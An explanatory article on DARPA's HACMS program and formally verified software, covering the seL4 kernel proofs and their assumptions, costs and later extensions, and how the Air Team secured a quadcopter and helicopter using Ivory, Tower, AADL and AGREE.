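# DARPA's HACMS program and formally verified software as a precedent for defense-funded AI safety

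## What was HACMS, and what does it mean to verify software?

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) was a research program run from 2012 to 2017 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. Its researchers rewrote critical software in a quadcopter, a helicopter and several ground vehicles, and proved mathematically that parts of the new code could not misbehave in certain ways. DARPA also hired professional hackers to attack the vehicles. The program is a possible precedent for AI safety because a military agency paid for a way to guarantee how software behaves and made much of the result public. How relevant the precedent is depends on what such a guarantee consists of.

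DARPA started HACMS because vehicles had become networks of computers that attackers could take over. A car of the time had 30 to 100 computers, which ran the brakes, the accelerator and the door locks. In 2011 Tadayoshi Kohno, Stefan Savage and their colleagues showed that an attacker could replace all of a car's software without touching the car. One method used a song on a CD. The file played normally on a PC, but it held more data than the car's CD player had set memory aside for. The player copied the excess over neighboring memory and then ran the attackers' own instructions, and from the player they could reach every other computer in the car. Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, who managed HACMS in succession, describe this attack in *The HACMS program* (2017) as an example of what they wanted to prevent. *DARPA unveils hack-proof drone based on UW, UCSD research*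 (University of Washington, 2014) reports that Fisher traced the program's origin to the two universities behind the car research, the University of California, San Diego and the University of Washington.

The error in the CD player is a buffer overflow, a common mistake in which code doesn't check the length of its input. Office computers are protected from such errors by patches and antivirus software. Fisher argued in her slides for DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012) that neither suits a vehicle. A vehicle's processors have little spare capacity and must meet strict deadlines, and a patch may need months of checking or even a recall. By the count on her slides, a third of vulnerabilities were in security software itself. She proposed writing software without such errors and proving that it has none.

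### A permitted zone

A small example shows what that involves. Suppose a drone must stay within 1,000 meters of its launch point. One function in its software receives the drone's position as two whole numbers, x meters east and y meters north, and returns "yes" if the position lies inside the permitted zone and "no" otherwise. (HACMS researchers built a real safeguard of this kind late in the program.)

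The specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, fits on one line. For every x and y, the function must return "yes" exactly when x² + y² ≤ 1,000,000. The programmer chooses how the code computes the answer.

The programmer writes the obvious code, which squares both numbers, adds them, and compares the sum with 1,000,000. Testers try the launch point, some positions just inside and just outside the boundary, and a few that are kilometers away. The function answers correctly each time, but it still has a bug. Many small processors store a whole number in 32 bits, so a sum that reaches 2³², or 4,294,967,296, starts again from zero. The square of 65,536 is exactly 2³², so the function computes a distance of zero for a drone 65,536 meters due east of its launch point and returns "yes". It also wrongly returns "yes" all the way around a ring less than eight meters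 wide, about 65.5 kilometers out, and in further rings beyond it.

More testing would be unlikely to find the ring. Two 32-bit numbers make 2⁶⁴ possible positions, about 18 billion billion, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Tests check only the cases that somebody runs. People have to extrapolate to the rest, which is usually reasonable, but an attacker looks for the cases where the extrapolation is wrong.

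A proof deals with all the positions together. Anyone who tries to prove the first version correct gets stuck at one step, the claim that the stored sum equals x² + y². That holds only if the sum stays below 2³², and nothing in the code ensures it. The failed step is the bug. The repair is to return "no" at once if either number is above 1,000 or below −1,000, and to do the squaring only after that. Now the proof goes through in two cases:

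- If either number is outside that range, its square alone exceeds 1,000,000. The position really is outside the zone, and "no" is right.
- If both numbers are within the range, the sum is at most 2,000,000. It cannot wrap around, so the comparison gives the same result as ordinary arithmetic.

Every position falls under one of the two cases, so the function is correct for all of them. For software of any substantial size, people do not trust an argument like this on paper. They write it in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, where a small checker examines each step and rejects any that does not follow. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification, with a machine checking the proof.

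The property proved here is functional correctness, which means that the specification allows everything the code does. This is stronger than the absence of one kind of flaw. The first version of the function was already memory-safe, meaning that it never read or wrote memory it should not. Memory safety would have been enough to stop the song on the CD, but it would have done nothing about the ring. Fisher drew the same distinction when she told Seffers and Ackerman, in *Software Increases Unmanned Craft Survivability*, that "you're actually positively proving that the software has the correct behavior".

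### What the proof leaves out

The proof concerns the code as written. For the real drone to stay in its zone, the compiler must also translate the code faithfully into machine instructions, and the processor must carry them out correctly. The satellite receiver must report the true position, no other program on the drone may overwrite the answer, and the autopilot must obey it. Engineers use the term trusted computing base for everything that must work correctly for a security property to hold. The correctness of each part is an assumption unless someone has proved it too. According to Fisher's launch slides, the proofs would hold provided that the hardware satisfied the hardware description and the environment satisfied the environmental description.

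Such assumptions do fail, as they did with CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy wrote at the French institute INRIA, along with a proof that its output behaves like the original program. In 2011 John Regehr's group reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including a few in CompCert, found by feeding the compilers randomly generated programs. Fisher and colleagues recount that the CompCert bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the description of the hardware. In the part that Leroy had proved, Regehr's group found no case of wrong code after about six years of processor time, though they found errors at that stage in every other compiler they tested.

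The specification can also be wrong. Suppose the officer in charge of the test range meant 1,000 feet and the engineer wrote down 1,000 meters. The function is still proved correct, but the drone may now fly more than three times as far as it should. No proof checker can catch this, because a proof only compares the code with the specification. An ordinary flight test would probably catch it within minutes. Proof and testing miss different errors, so it makes sense to use both. Fisher and colleagues also recommend testing first because it clears out obvious bugs with little effort before anyone spends months on a proof.

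### Cheap checks and expensive proofs

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, and full proof is the most demanding of them. Fisher and colleagues arrange these methods by how much effort they take and how strong their guarantees are. Methods that take more effort mostly give stronger guarantees.

The easiest method is type checking, which is built into many programming languages. A type checker would reject a program that passed a word to the zone function where a number belongs. It works on any amount of code, but it would accept the faulty first version. Static analyzers go further and examine code for particular kinds of error without running it. One that looked for arithmetic overflow could have warned about the ring. Facebook's analyzer Infer checks a change to the company's apps in less than ten minutes, and programmers must deal with its findings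 before the change goes in. However, it covers only two fairly simple kinds of error. Model checkers search all the states that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach. Engineers at Amazon Web Services adopted one because one-in-a-million coincidences, which testers hardly ever see, happen every second in systems as large as theirs.

Automatic theorem provers search for a proof without human help, and the repaired zone function should be easy for them. Larger programs need people to guide the proof by hand in a proof assistant. This method gives the strongest guarantees, but as of 2017 it required PhD-level skill and worked for programs of up to roughly 100,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide.

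Nobody can simply automate the strong end. Brookings' *Pentagon Looks to Fix “Pervasive Vulnerability” in Drones*, a republished Wired article about HACMS, cites Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. A universal bug checker is therefore impossible, but people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one written with the proof in mind. HACMS used methods from most of this range, so "verified" meant full functional correctness for some parts of its vehicles and only memory safety for others.

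### How DARPA set up the program

Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, joined DARPA in 2011. She presented the program to potential bidders in February 2012, work began that August, and the teams gave their final demonstration in April 2017. DARPA's *HACMS* describes the aim as technology for building "high-assurance" systems, defined as functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties. The original plan relied heavily on synthesis, in which an engineer would write the specification and a tool would generate both the code and a proof that the code met it. Other teams designed restricted programming languages that rule out whole classes of error, or wrote code and proof side by side. Fisher told Seffers and Ackerman that the program had given up on verifying existing code and would verify only new code. She also wanted proofs that could be combined,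 so that joining two verified components would not require a new proof from scratch.

Published figures for the cost of HACMS disagree. Brookings reported $60 million over four years, while AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot* gives a range of $50 million to $80 million over four and a half years. The aircraft part of the program cost $18 million, according to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that supplied the operating system. The figures in DARPA's budget documents add up to more, about $103 million for fiscal years 2012 through 2017. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2013) lists $8.3 million for 2012. Later editions list $16.1 million for 2013 (2014 edition), $23.9 million for 2014 and a planned $24 million for 2015 (2015 edition), $20.5 million for 2016 (2017 edition), and $10.3 million for 2017 (2018 edition).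 Part of the gap may come from work on Internet applications, which DARPA had added to the same budget line by the later years.

The work ran in three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the researchers had to hand working vehicles to a Red Team of experts hired to attack them. The Red Team checked whether each vehicle still did its job and how hard it was to break into. Under the rules on Fisher's slides, an attack succeeded if it injected arbitrary code, forced sensors to deliver false values or kept the users from achieving their mission. The same team had attacked the four unmodified vehicles at the start, to set a baseline, and had taken over all of them.

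DARPA chose the vehicles in pairs, each with an open research vehicle that every researcher in the program could take apart and a restricted one that only people from the organizations connected with it could work on. The air pair was a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The ground pair was at first a small robot and an American-built car. Researchers developed their tools on the open vehicle, and the restricted vehicle's engineers then applied them to the restricted one. DARPA required no security clearance from the teams working on formal methods, although it asked the vehicle experts and the Red Team what classified work they could support. This arrangement is relevant as a precedent because it let university groups work on a military problem with code they could publish.

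### The threat model

A claim that a vehicle resists attack means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to be able and unable to do. In the HACMS threat model, as described by Fisher and colleagues, attackers have complete knowledge of the system, including its design process, architecture and all of its source code, but no physical access to it. The hardware is assumed to be correct.

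The first condition favors the attacker and means that the defense could not rely on secrecy, while the other two favor the defender. Fisher and colleagues exclude physical attacks because a remote attacker can hit many vehicles at once across a wide area, while physical attacks on that scale take far more resources. They made the assumption about hardware only to limit the program's scope. They also confine their argument to errors in implementing software, and name weak passwords, careless or malicious users, and side-channel leaks as separate problems.

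### Why 2012

Proponents of formal methods had promised software without exploitable bugs for decades and had not delivered it. Fisher and colleagues give four reasons for trying again. Computers had become much faster, which helps because many of the methods search enormous numbers of possibilities. The search programs had also improved. Many of them work by solving the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is to determine whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Questions about code can be translated into this form. For the zone function, each bit of x and y becomes a variable, and the formula is true when the code's result differs from the specification's. Any solution is an input that exposes a bug, such as x = 65,536 and y = 0, and if no solution exists, the function is correct.

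Daniel Le Berre and colleagues measured the progress by running a decade's winning SAT solvers on the same machine. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. This 25-fold gain came from better algorithms alone and excludes any gain from faster chips.

The third reason was that tools had matured enough for people other than their inventors to use them. The fourth, which Fisher and colleagues call more subjective, was that critical systems had grown so complex that their builders could see testing was no longer enough. But two finished pieces of software, CompCert and seL4, gave DARPA the confidence to pay for the program. seL4 is a microkernel, the smallest core of an operating system and the only part that runs with full privileges. Its Australian developers had proved that its code meets its specification.

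## How was the seL4 kernel proved correct, and what does the proof assume?

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, with access to all memory and every device, so an error in it can damage anything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a design that keeps this privileged code small. It gives programs separate areas of memory, switches the processor between them, passes messages, delivers signals from the hardware, and does little else. Even device drivers, which are part of the kernel in most operating systems, run on seL4 as ordinary programs. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. Most of the researchers worked at NICTA, a research center funded by the Australian government.

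Early microkernels were slow because programs outside the kernel had to exchange messages through it, whereas the parts of a large kernel can call each other directly. Heiser and Elphinstone credit Jochen Liedtke's L4 design with making these messages about ten times faster, and L4 kernels later ran on billions of mobile devices. seL4 is an L4 kernel, and its developers wanted to keep that speed. A UCLA team that tried to verify a kernel in the 1970s had to simplify it so much that it ran about ten times slower, and they finished only a fifth of the proofs about its code.

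### Capabilities

A program on seL4 can affect something outside itself only if it holds a capability, which is a reference to an object with a set of access rights to it. The objects include pages of memory, threads (running sequences of instructions) and endpoints, through which one thread sends a message to another. The kernel keeps the capabilities in its own memory, so programs can't forge them. Five of seL4's six system calls, the requests that a program can make of the kernel, require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the processor.

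*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of seL4's use in HACMS, gives an example with two components, A and B. A has the right to send to an endpoint, and B has the right to receive from it. A can therefore send B messages, but it can't stop B's thread or write to B's memory, because it has no capability for either. A program can pass a capability to another program only if it also has a right called "grant".

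After startup, the seL4 kernel never allocates memory on its own. A program that wants a new thread has to give up some of its own free memory to hold the kernel's records about that thread. Every piece of the kernel's working data therefore belongs to some program. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) call this essential for stating and proving the security properties they added later.

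### Three descriptions of one kernel

The specification of the zone function fitted on one line. seL4's abstract specification took 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It covers the effect of every system call, including what happens when a program makes a faulty request, but it leaves open how the kernel achieves the effect. The scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, shows how the layers differ:

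- In the abstract specification, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. Any choice is correct.
- In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority, and takes the first thread that can run. This layer fixes every algorithm and data structure.
- In the C code, the queues are linked lists, and the scheduler follows and updates pointers in memory.

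The middle layer began as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics for a tool to translate it into Isabelle. The prototype was a compromise between operating-system developers, who tend to design upward from the hardware for speed, and people who write proofs, who prefer to start from a simple model. The developers connected it to a simulated processor and ran real programs on it before the C version existed. They then rewrote it by hand in C, because Haskell programs need supporting code that is much bigger than seL4 itself and interrupts them at unpredictable moments to reclaim memory. The translation from Haskell doesn't have to be faithful, because the proof connects the C code to whatever the tool produced in Isabelle.

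### Refinement

Program C refines specification A if every behavior of C is also a behavior of A, or beh(C) ⊆ beh(A). A behavior is a sequence of states, limited to what user programs can observe. The code can be correct without having every behavior the specification allows. For example, the specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, while the C code picks one by a fixed rule.

A kernel has far too many behaviors to compare one by one, so the team compared single steps. They chose a relation R between states of the code, written s, and states of the specification, written σ. R(s, σ) means roughly that σ is an accurate summary of s, and it may hold only if the two states look the same to user programs. Two conditions are then enough for refinement:

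1. For every initial state s of the code there is an initial state σ of the specification with R(s, σ).
2. If R(s, σ) holds and the code can step from s to s′, then the specification can step from σ to some σ′ with R(s′, σ′).

The code and the specification start in matching states, and whatever step the code takes next, the specification allows a step that makes them match again. By induction, the specification allows everything the code does. This method is called forward simulation.

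Suppose threads 1 and 2 are ready to run, and thread 3 is still in a queue although it is now waiting for a message. The 2009 scheduler checked each thread it found in a queue and skipped those that couldn't run. If the programmer had forgotten this check, the code could have moved to a state in which thread 3 was running. The abstract specification allows only thread 1, thread 2 or the idle thread to run, so no matching σ′ exists, and the person writing the proof would have got stuck at that step.

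The second condition often holds only because of invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that are true in every state the kernel can reach. Some are simple, such as that no two objects overlap in memory, or that the links in a list point back correctly. More complicated invariants justify shortcuts in the code. For example, before a program reuses a region of memory, the kernel must check that nothing still refers to the old contents. It does this by checking whether the region's capability has any descendants in a tree that records which capabilities came from which, rather than by searching all of memory. This is safe because every object still in use has a capability pointing to it, and every capability that points into the region descends from the region's own capability. If there are no descendants, nothing in the region is in use.

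The team wrote two refinement proofs. The first showed that the executable specification refines the abstract one, meaning that the abstract specification allows all of its behaviors. The second showed that the C code refines the executable specification, so the abstract specification also allows every behavior of the C code. About 80% of the effort in the first proof went into showing that every kernel operation preserves each of more than 150 invariants, including invariants that seem unrelated to the operation.

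The proof uses a deliberately crude model of user programs, in which a program may change any memory it can access, in any way, at any moment. The theorem therefore covers buggy and malicious programs too. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no program can make the kernel crash, loop forever or overflow a buffer.

Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects, in addition to 16 that student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another processor had found before verification began in earnest. Most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification or missed updates. In one, the hardware used 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but the code checked for zero. None was a deep flaw in an algorithm, because those had already been fixed during the earlier proof. That proof had led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them to fix bugs.

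### From C to machine code

In 2009 the proof stopped at the C code, and the team had to assume that the compiler translated it correctly. Using CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, still left room for errors in steps that hadn't been proved. Regehr's group tested CompCert with Csmith, their generator of random programs, and found bugs outside the proved part. The seL4 team ran into a similar problem when they first compiled the kernel with CompCert and it crashed. The instructions for linking the compiled pieces into one file relied on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee (GCC was the usual compiler). Neither proof covered those instructions, so the crash didn't show that either proof was wrong.

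That gap was easy to fix. A harder one was that CompCert's theorem applies only to programs that follow the C standard, and kernel programmers break the standard on purpose, for instance by treating a plain number as a memory address. CompCert translated such code as the team expected, but the theorem did not guarantee that it would.

Instead of trusting the compiler, the team checked its output. They started from a formal model of the ARM processor, written at Cambridge and extensively compared with real chips. For each function in the kernel, one tool works out what the machine code does according to this model, and automatic provers then try to show that this behavior refines the C version. A faulty translation would fail the check, although people still have to trust the checking tools. By 2014, when GCC optimized the code only lightly, the check worked for all the functions in the original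 proof except some that use special hardware instructions. With the stronger optimization that the team normally used, it worked for 214 of 266 functions.

The 2009 paper reported 224 processor cycles for a one-way message, against 206 on the same hardware for OKL4, a related kernel with hand-tuned assembly code, but the 224 cycles were for an optimized path that nobody had yet verified. According to the 2014 paper, verifying that path uncovered a few errors in rare cases, and the extra checks raised the figure to 259 before further tuning brought it down to 227. The best unverified version took 188. Proof at the level of C therefore reduced speed only a little, far less than the UCLA slowdown.

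But in 2014, the kernel that averaged 227 cycles was not quite the same as the one with a proof down to machine code. The 227 figure is the average of 220 cycles for a call and 234 for a reply, both measured with strong optimization. With light optimization, the same operations took 304 and 323 cycles, and even then the machine-code proof did not cover the fast path.

### The security theorems

Functional correctness does not guarantee that the specification itself is secure. An unusual sequence of permitted system calls might still let one program take over another, so the team proved three further properties of the abstract specification.

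All three refer to an access-control policy. An engineer writes the policy by sorting everything in the system into labeled groups and drawing arrows to show what authority each group has over the others, such as permission to read, write or send. A state conforms to the policy if nothing in it has more authority than the arrows allow.

**Authority confinement** means that if the system's state conforms to a policy before a kernel step, it still conforms to that policy afterward. An engineer can therefore read off the policy the most authority that a program will ever have. This can't hold for policies that let one group hand capabilities to another, so the theorem requires that no "grant" arrow runs between groups. It also requires that the running program doesn't have full control over another group. A trusted program may have such control, but then someone has to verify separately that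 it doesn't misuse it.

**Integrity** means that a step on behalf of a program changes only what the policy lets that program change. In the example, A can alter only B's message buffer and whether B's thread is waiting or running, apart from A's own state. Integrity covers a single step, and confinement ensures that the same policy still applies at the next one, so together they cover a whole run, whatever code A contains.

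Both properties concern single steps. Refinement means that every step of the C code matches a step of the specification, so they also hold for the code without further proof. The two proofs took only 7.4 person-months.

**Confidentiality** means that a program can't learn what it has no permission to read. This is harder to state, because nothing in the kernel's state after a step shows what information went into it. The way around this is to compare two runs that differ only in the secret. If program A can notice any difference between them, information has reached it. Write s ≈ₚ t if partition P cannot distinguish states s and t, and suppose that partition Q is running and may send information to P. Leaving the scheduler aside, the condition for one step is:

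- If s ≈ₚ t and s ≈_Q t, and the kernel steps from s to s′ and from t to t′, then s′ ≈ₚ t′.

Any new information that reaches P must then have come from Q. If Q is not permitted to pass information to P, then s ≈ₚ t alone must be enough.

Refinement doesn't automatically preserve confidentiality. Klein and colleagues give an example in which the specification allows a variable v₁, which A can read, to be set to either 0 or 1. A programmer implements this by setting v₁ to the opposite of B's secret bit, v₂. The specification allows every run of this code, so the code refines the specification, but A can now work out B's secret from v₁. Refinement is checked one run at a time, so it misses this leak, which shows up only when two runs are compared.

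The team responded by removing from the specification every open choice whose result a program could see. If only one outcome is correct, a programmer cannot make the outcome depend on a secret. One such choice was in the abstract scheduler, which had been free to pick any ready thread. The team also changed the real scheduler to give partitions fixed turns, because one partition's activity could influence when another ran. The work took 40.7 person-months, about half of it for the confidentiality proofs. The team estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

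The theorem holds only for systems that meet certain restrictions. All interrupts except the timer's must be off, so device drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention. No partition may be able to destroy anything it shares with another, since the other could notice and the two could use this as a signal.

### Size and cost

Published line counts for seL4 vary because they cover different parts of the code at different times. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and later accounts put it at about 10,000. A NICTA announcement, quoted on the Secure Coding mailing list, gave 7,500 verified lines, which is roughly 8,700 minus the 1,200 lines of startup code that the proof left out.

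*Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives the length of the proof as more than 150,000 lines, which is close to the size of the two refinement proofs alone. The usual figure of 200,000 includes libraries and automatically generated proofs. By 2014, the security theorems and other additions had brought the total to 480,000 lines. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) puts it at over 600,000 a few years later, and *Proof Robustness in the seL4® verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) puts it at a million, by then for three processor architectures.

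The 2014 paper has the most detailed account of the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and Haskell prototype | 2 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Authority confinement and integrity | 0.6 |
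| Confidentiality, including changes to the kernel and specification | 3.4 |
| Machine-code proof | 2 |

The functional correctness proof took about 20 person-years, for a kernel that took 2.2 to design and write. Nearly half of the 20 went into tools that other projects could use. The team estimated that people who already knew the method could build a similar kernel in eight person-years, including the proof, which is about twice the standard estimate for writing one without a proof. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* gives a factor of five instead of two, which is closer to the effort the team actually spent.

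The seL4 team also compared its costs with certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. seL4 cost $362 per line of code, a little over a third of the industry's $1,000 rule of thumb for the second-highest certification level. The 2009 paper gave the industry figure as $10,000, which the 2014 paper calls an embarrassing typo.

Changing verified software takes extra work, and the amount is hard to guess from the size of the change. One new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding a capability that a program can use once to reply to a message changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took a person-year.

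From data on seL4 and other proofs, Klein and colleagues infer that proof effort may grow with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long would need four times the work. They chained together several separate correlations to reach this estimate, and they don't offer it as a reliable forecasting model. If it is roughly right, it is a strong reason to verify small pieces and isolate the rest.

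### What the proof assumes

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues opened their 2009 talk with a slide that promised "0 bugs", with an asterisk leading to the words "conditions apply". The main conditions, as the papers up to 2014 and *Provably Trustworthy Systems* describe them, are these:

- **The hardware works as the model describes.** Overheating can break this assumption, and so can a design fault. One of the team's development boards often produced interrupts that the kernel had switched off, which is impossible in the model. Going by the proof alone, a programmer could have deleted the code that handled them.
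- **Some low-level code is correct.** This includes the startup code, the assembly code that saves and restores a program's state when the processor switches to another, and the management of caches, the processor's small stores of recently used data.
- **Devices do not write directly to memory.** Many devices can do this without going through the kernel, and the security theorems effectively assume that the feature is off.
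- **The system starts with the right capabilities.** A general-purpose program sets them up from a written description. The team proved its design correct, but not its code.
- **Only one processor core runs the kernel.** Proofs about programs that run in parallel are much harder.

The model also does not include time, so the confidentiality theorem does not rule out timing channels. If an operation takes longer when a secret bit is 1, a program with a clock may work out the bit. According to the 2014 paper, seL4 has known channels that the theorem does not cover.

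To fly safely, a helicopter's flight controls must also respond before a deadline. The team used a separate tool to calculate upper limits on the kernel's delays. Their first analysis gave a worst case of about one second, so they restructured parts of the code. Afterward, the guaranteed limit for responding to an interrupt was 481 microseconds, and the longest delay they measured was 95 microseconds. Makers of commercial real-time systems typically claimed delays of a few microseconds, but these claims mostly came from tests of simpler kernels.

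Klein and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of attack have defeated many security proofs. They say a proof can fail because its logic is wrong, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the property it proves doesn't mean what people thought. Machine checking makes the first very unlikely but does little to prevent the other two. The crash with CompCert happened because an assumption failed, even though the people involved knew the proof better than anyone.

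Testing also depends on assumptions, mainly that the test cases resemble real use. Klein and colleagues point out that tests that exercise every path through the code could still miss a mistake in managing the processor's memory tables, because the fault would be in the data rather than the path. A proof at least gives engineers a list of what remains to be checked, which they can use to target their tests.

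### The proofs in 2026

Each proof applies to one processor type and one configuration of the kernel, so the team has had to repeat or adapt much of the work for others. Proofcraft, a company founded in 2021 with June Andronick as chief executive and Gerwin Klein as chief scientist, now does much of this work. In August 2026 it completed the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit version of the ARM architecture (Proofcraft, 2026). Proofs of functional correctness and integrity already existed for AArch64, so it now has the full set of isolation theorems for the kernel's code. Work on proving that the system starts up in the correct configuration had only begun.

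In June Proofcraft also finished proving the functional correctness of seL4's real-time version on RISC-V, an open processor design. This version is called MCS, for "mixed-criticality systems", in which vital and less important software share a processor. MCS changed so much of the kernel that verifying it took years. The proof is to be ported to 64-bit ARM under PROVERS, a later DARPA program. The June result doesn't include the security theorems, so no version of the kernel yet has both the real-time features and a proof of confidentiality.

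Two older restrictions have also begun to loosen. The confidentiality proof used to require a single timetable for the partitions, built into the kernel and fixed for as long as the system ran. Since June a system can switch between timetables, for example from longer turns during startup to shorter ones in operation, and the proof covers this. Proofcraft is also extending the proofs to multicore machines that run a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

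## How were the quadcopter and the helicopter secured?

seL4 can keep programs apart, but engineers still have to decide how to divide a vehicle's software into partitions and which partitions may communicate. They also have to write the programs that control the vehicle so that a malicious message can't corrupt them. The HACMS Air Team developed its methods on a hobby quadcopter and then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the team. The other members were Boeing, the University of Minnesota, the seL4 developers and Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods.

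### Three versions of the quadcopter

The team started with an ArduCopter, a commercial quadcopter whose autopilot was one undivided program with no security. In the first six months they fitted a more powerful processor and adapted the program to run on FreeRTOS, an open-source real-time operating system, which is a kind designed to complete tasks by set deadlines. Then they replaced the software piece by piece. Galois designed a restricted programming language, Ivory, and used it to rewrite the flight controls and the code for communicating with the ground station. The seL4 developers wrote a new real-time operating system, eChronos, and the quadcopter was flying with it by January 2014, according to Trustworthy Systems. The team also added a module that detects when an attacker floods the radio link with messages.

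Fisher and colleagues report that the result was about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The quadcopter could stay stable and hold its height and heading, but the team had finished only about 80% of its navigation between GPS waypoints. They say the team proved that the software is memory-safe, that it drops malformed or unauthenticated messages, and that every authenticated, well-formed message the quadcopter receives eventually reaches the motor controller. An attacker can still jam the radio so that no messages arrive.

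This version was a poor model for a military aircraft, because designers can rarely replace all the software on an existing system. In the second phase the team therefore made the quadcopter more like the helicopter. It split the work between two computers connected by a CAN bus, the kind of network that cars use. The flight computer reads the sensors and drives the motors. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, directs the flight plan and runs the camera. The team deliberately put some unverified software on the mission computer: a Linux program that finds objects of a chosen color in the camera's picture, and Linux's drivers for the camera and WiFi.

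The mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions. One contained the critical code, including everything that handled messages from the ground station. The other contained a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, which ran Linux and the camera program. In the third phase, the team finished a formal model of the architecture and added a geofence, which overrides other software to keep the quadcopter inside a set area.

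### Ivory and Tower

Most programmers of embedded systems use C or C++, which are not memory-safe and are hard to analyze. Ivory leaves out the features of C that cause the most trouble. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, explains that every array in Ivory has a fixed length, programs can't do arithmetic on memory addresses, and a reference to memory can never be empty. A program may convert an 8-bit number to a 16-bit one, because the value always fits. If a value might not fit, the programmer has to supply a default. Ivory doesn't allow the kind of buffer overflow that let the song on the CD take over a car.

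Ivory's compiler produces C code, which runs on the vehicle. Galois made up for Ivory's restrictions by building it inside Haskell, so programmers could use all of Haskell to generate repetitive Ivory code. For example, Galois described the quadcopter's Kalman filters, which estimate its motion from noisy sensor readings, as a few matrix operations, which Haskell expanded into long stretches of C. Galois wrote about 10,000 lines this way in less than two engineer-years, and these generated about 50,000 lines of C.

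A companion language, Tower, describes the tasks that run side by side and the connections between them. Its compiler generates the code that starts the tasks and passes data between them. Galois' *Programming Languages for High Assurance Autonomous Vehicles* (2014) explains that this code keeps Ivory's type-safety guarantees because it consists entirely of Ivory macros.

Memory safety was especially important on the flight computer because eChronos can't isolate tasks as seL4 does. eChronos is meant for small processors without memory protection, so one faulty task could overwrite another's data. The team therefore had to keep such errors out of the code.

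But Ivory doesn't guarantee functional correctness. It would accept an autopilot that banked left in response to every command to bank right. Its memory safety guarantee also doesn't cover ordinary C code that an Ivory program calls. According to Galois's project page, the company's autopilot reused some ArduCopter components in this way.

### AADL and AGREE

The team modeled both vehicles in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard notation for describing a system's processors, networks and programs, and how they connect. The model specifies each component's interface but leaves out its inner workings. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) reports that the quadcopter's model had more than 7,000 lines and covered 35 threads.

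Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built a tool called AGREE that adds a contract to each component in such a model. A contract consists of assumptions about the component's inputs and guarantees about its outputs. AGREE tries to prove that if every component satisfies its contract, the whole system satisfies its own contract.

Take a simplified mission computer in which commands from the radio go first to a crypto component, which checks that they are authentic, and then to a driver that puts them on the bus to the flight computer. The contracts might be:

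| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto component (C) | Only the ground station has the key | Every command it passes on comes from the ground station |
| Bus driver (B) | Every command it receives comes from the ground station | Every command it sends is one that it received |
| Whole mission computer (M) | Only the ground station has the key | Every command it sends to the flight computer comes from the ground station |

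Write A(C) for the crypto component's assumption, G(C) for its guarantee, and so on. AGREE then has three statements to prove, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies":

1. A(M) → A(C)
2. A(M) ∧ G(C) → A(B)
3. A(M) ∧ G(C) ∧ G(B) → G(M)

The first follows immediately because the two assumptions are the same. The second holds because the model's only connection carrying commands to the bus driver starts at the crypto component. The third holds because every command to the flight computer goes through the driver, which sends only what it received.

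If an engineer connected the camera software directly to the bus driver to let it correct the course faster, the second statement would become false, because the driver could then receive commands that never went through the crypto component. AGREE would produce a counterexample, such as a run in which the camera software sends a command and the driver forwards it.

A component's output can also depend on what happened earlier, so AGREE reasons about sequences of time steps. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rules. If H(p) means that p has been true at every step so far, the third statement becomes H(A(M)) ∧ H(G(C)) ∧ H(G(B)) → G(M).

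When components form a loop, their contracts can justify each other circularly. For example, two components might each receive the other's output, assume it is positive, and guarantee a positive output in return. Each contract then relies on the other, and nothing establishes that either number is positive in the first place. AGREE prevents this by putting the components in a fixed order. To justify a component's assumption at the current step, it can use the current guarantees of components earlier in the order. It can use any other guarantee only as it held at previous steps.

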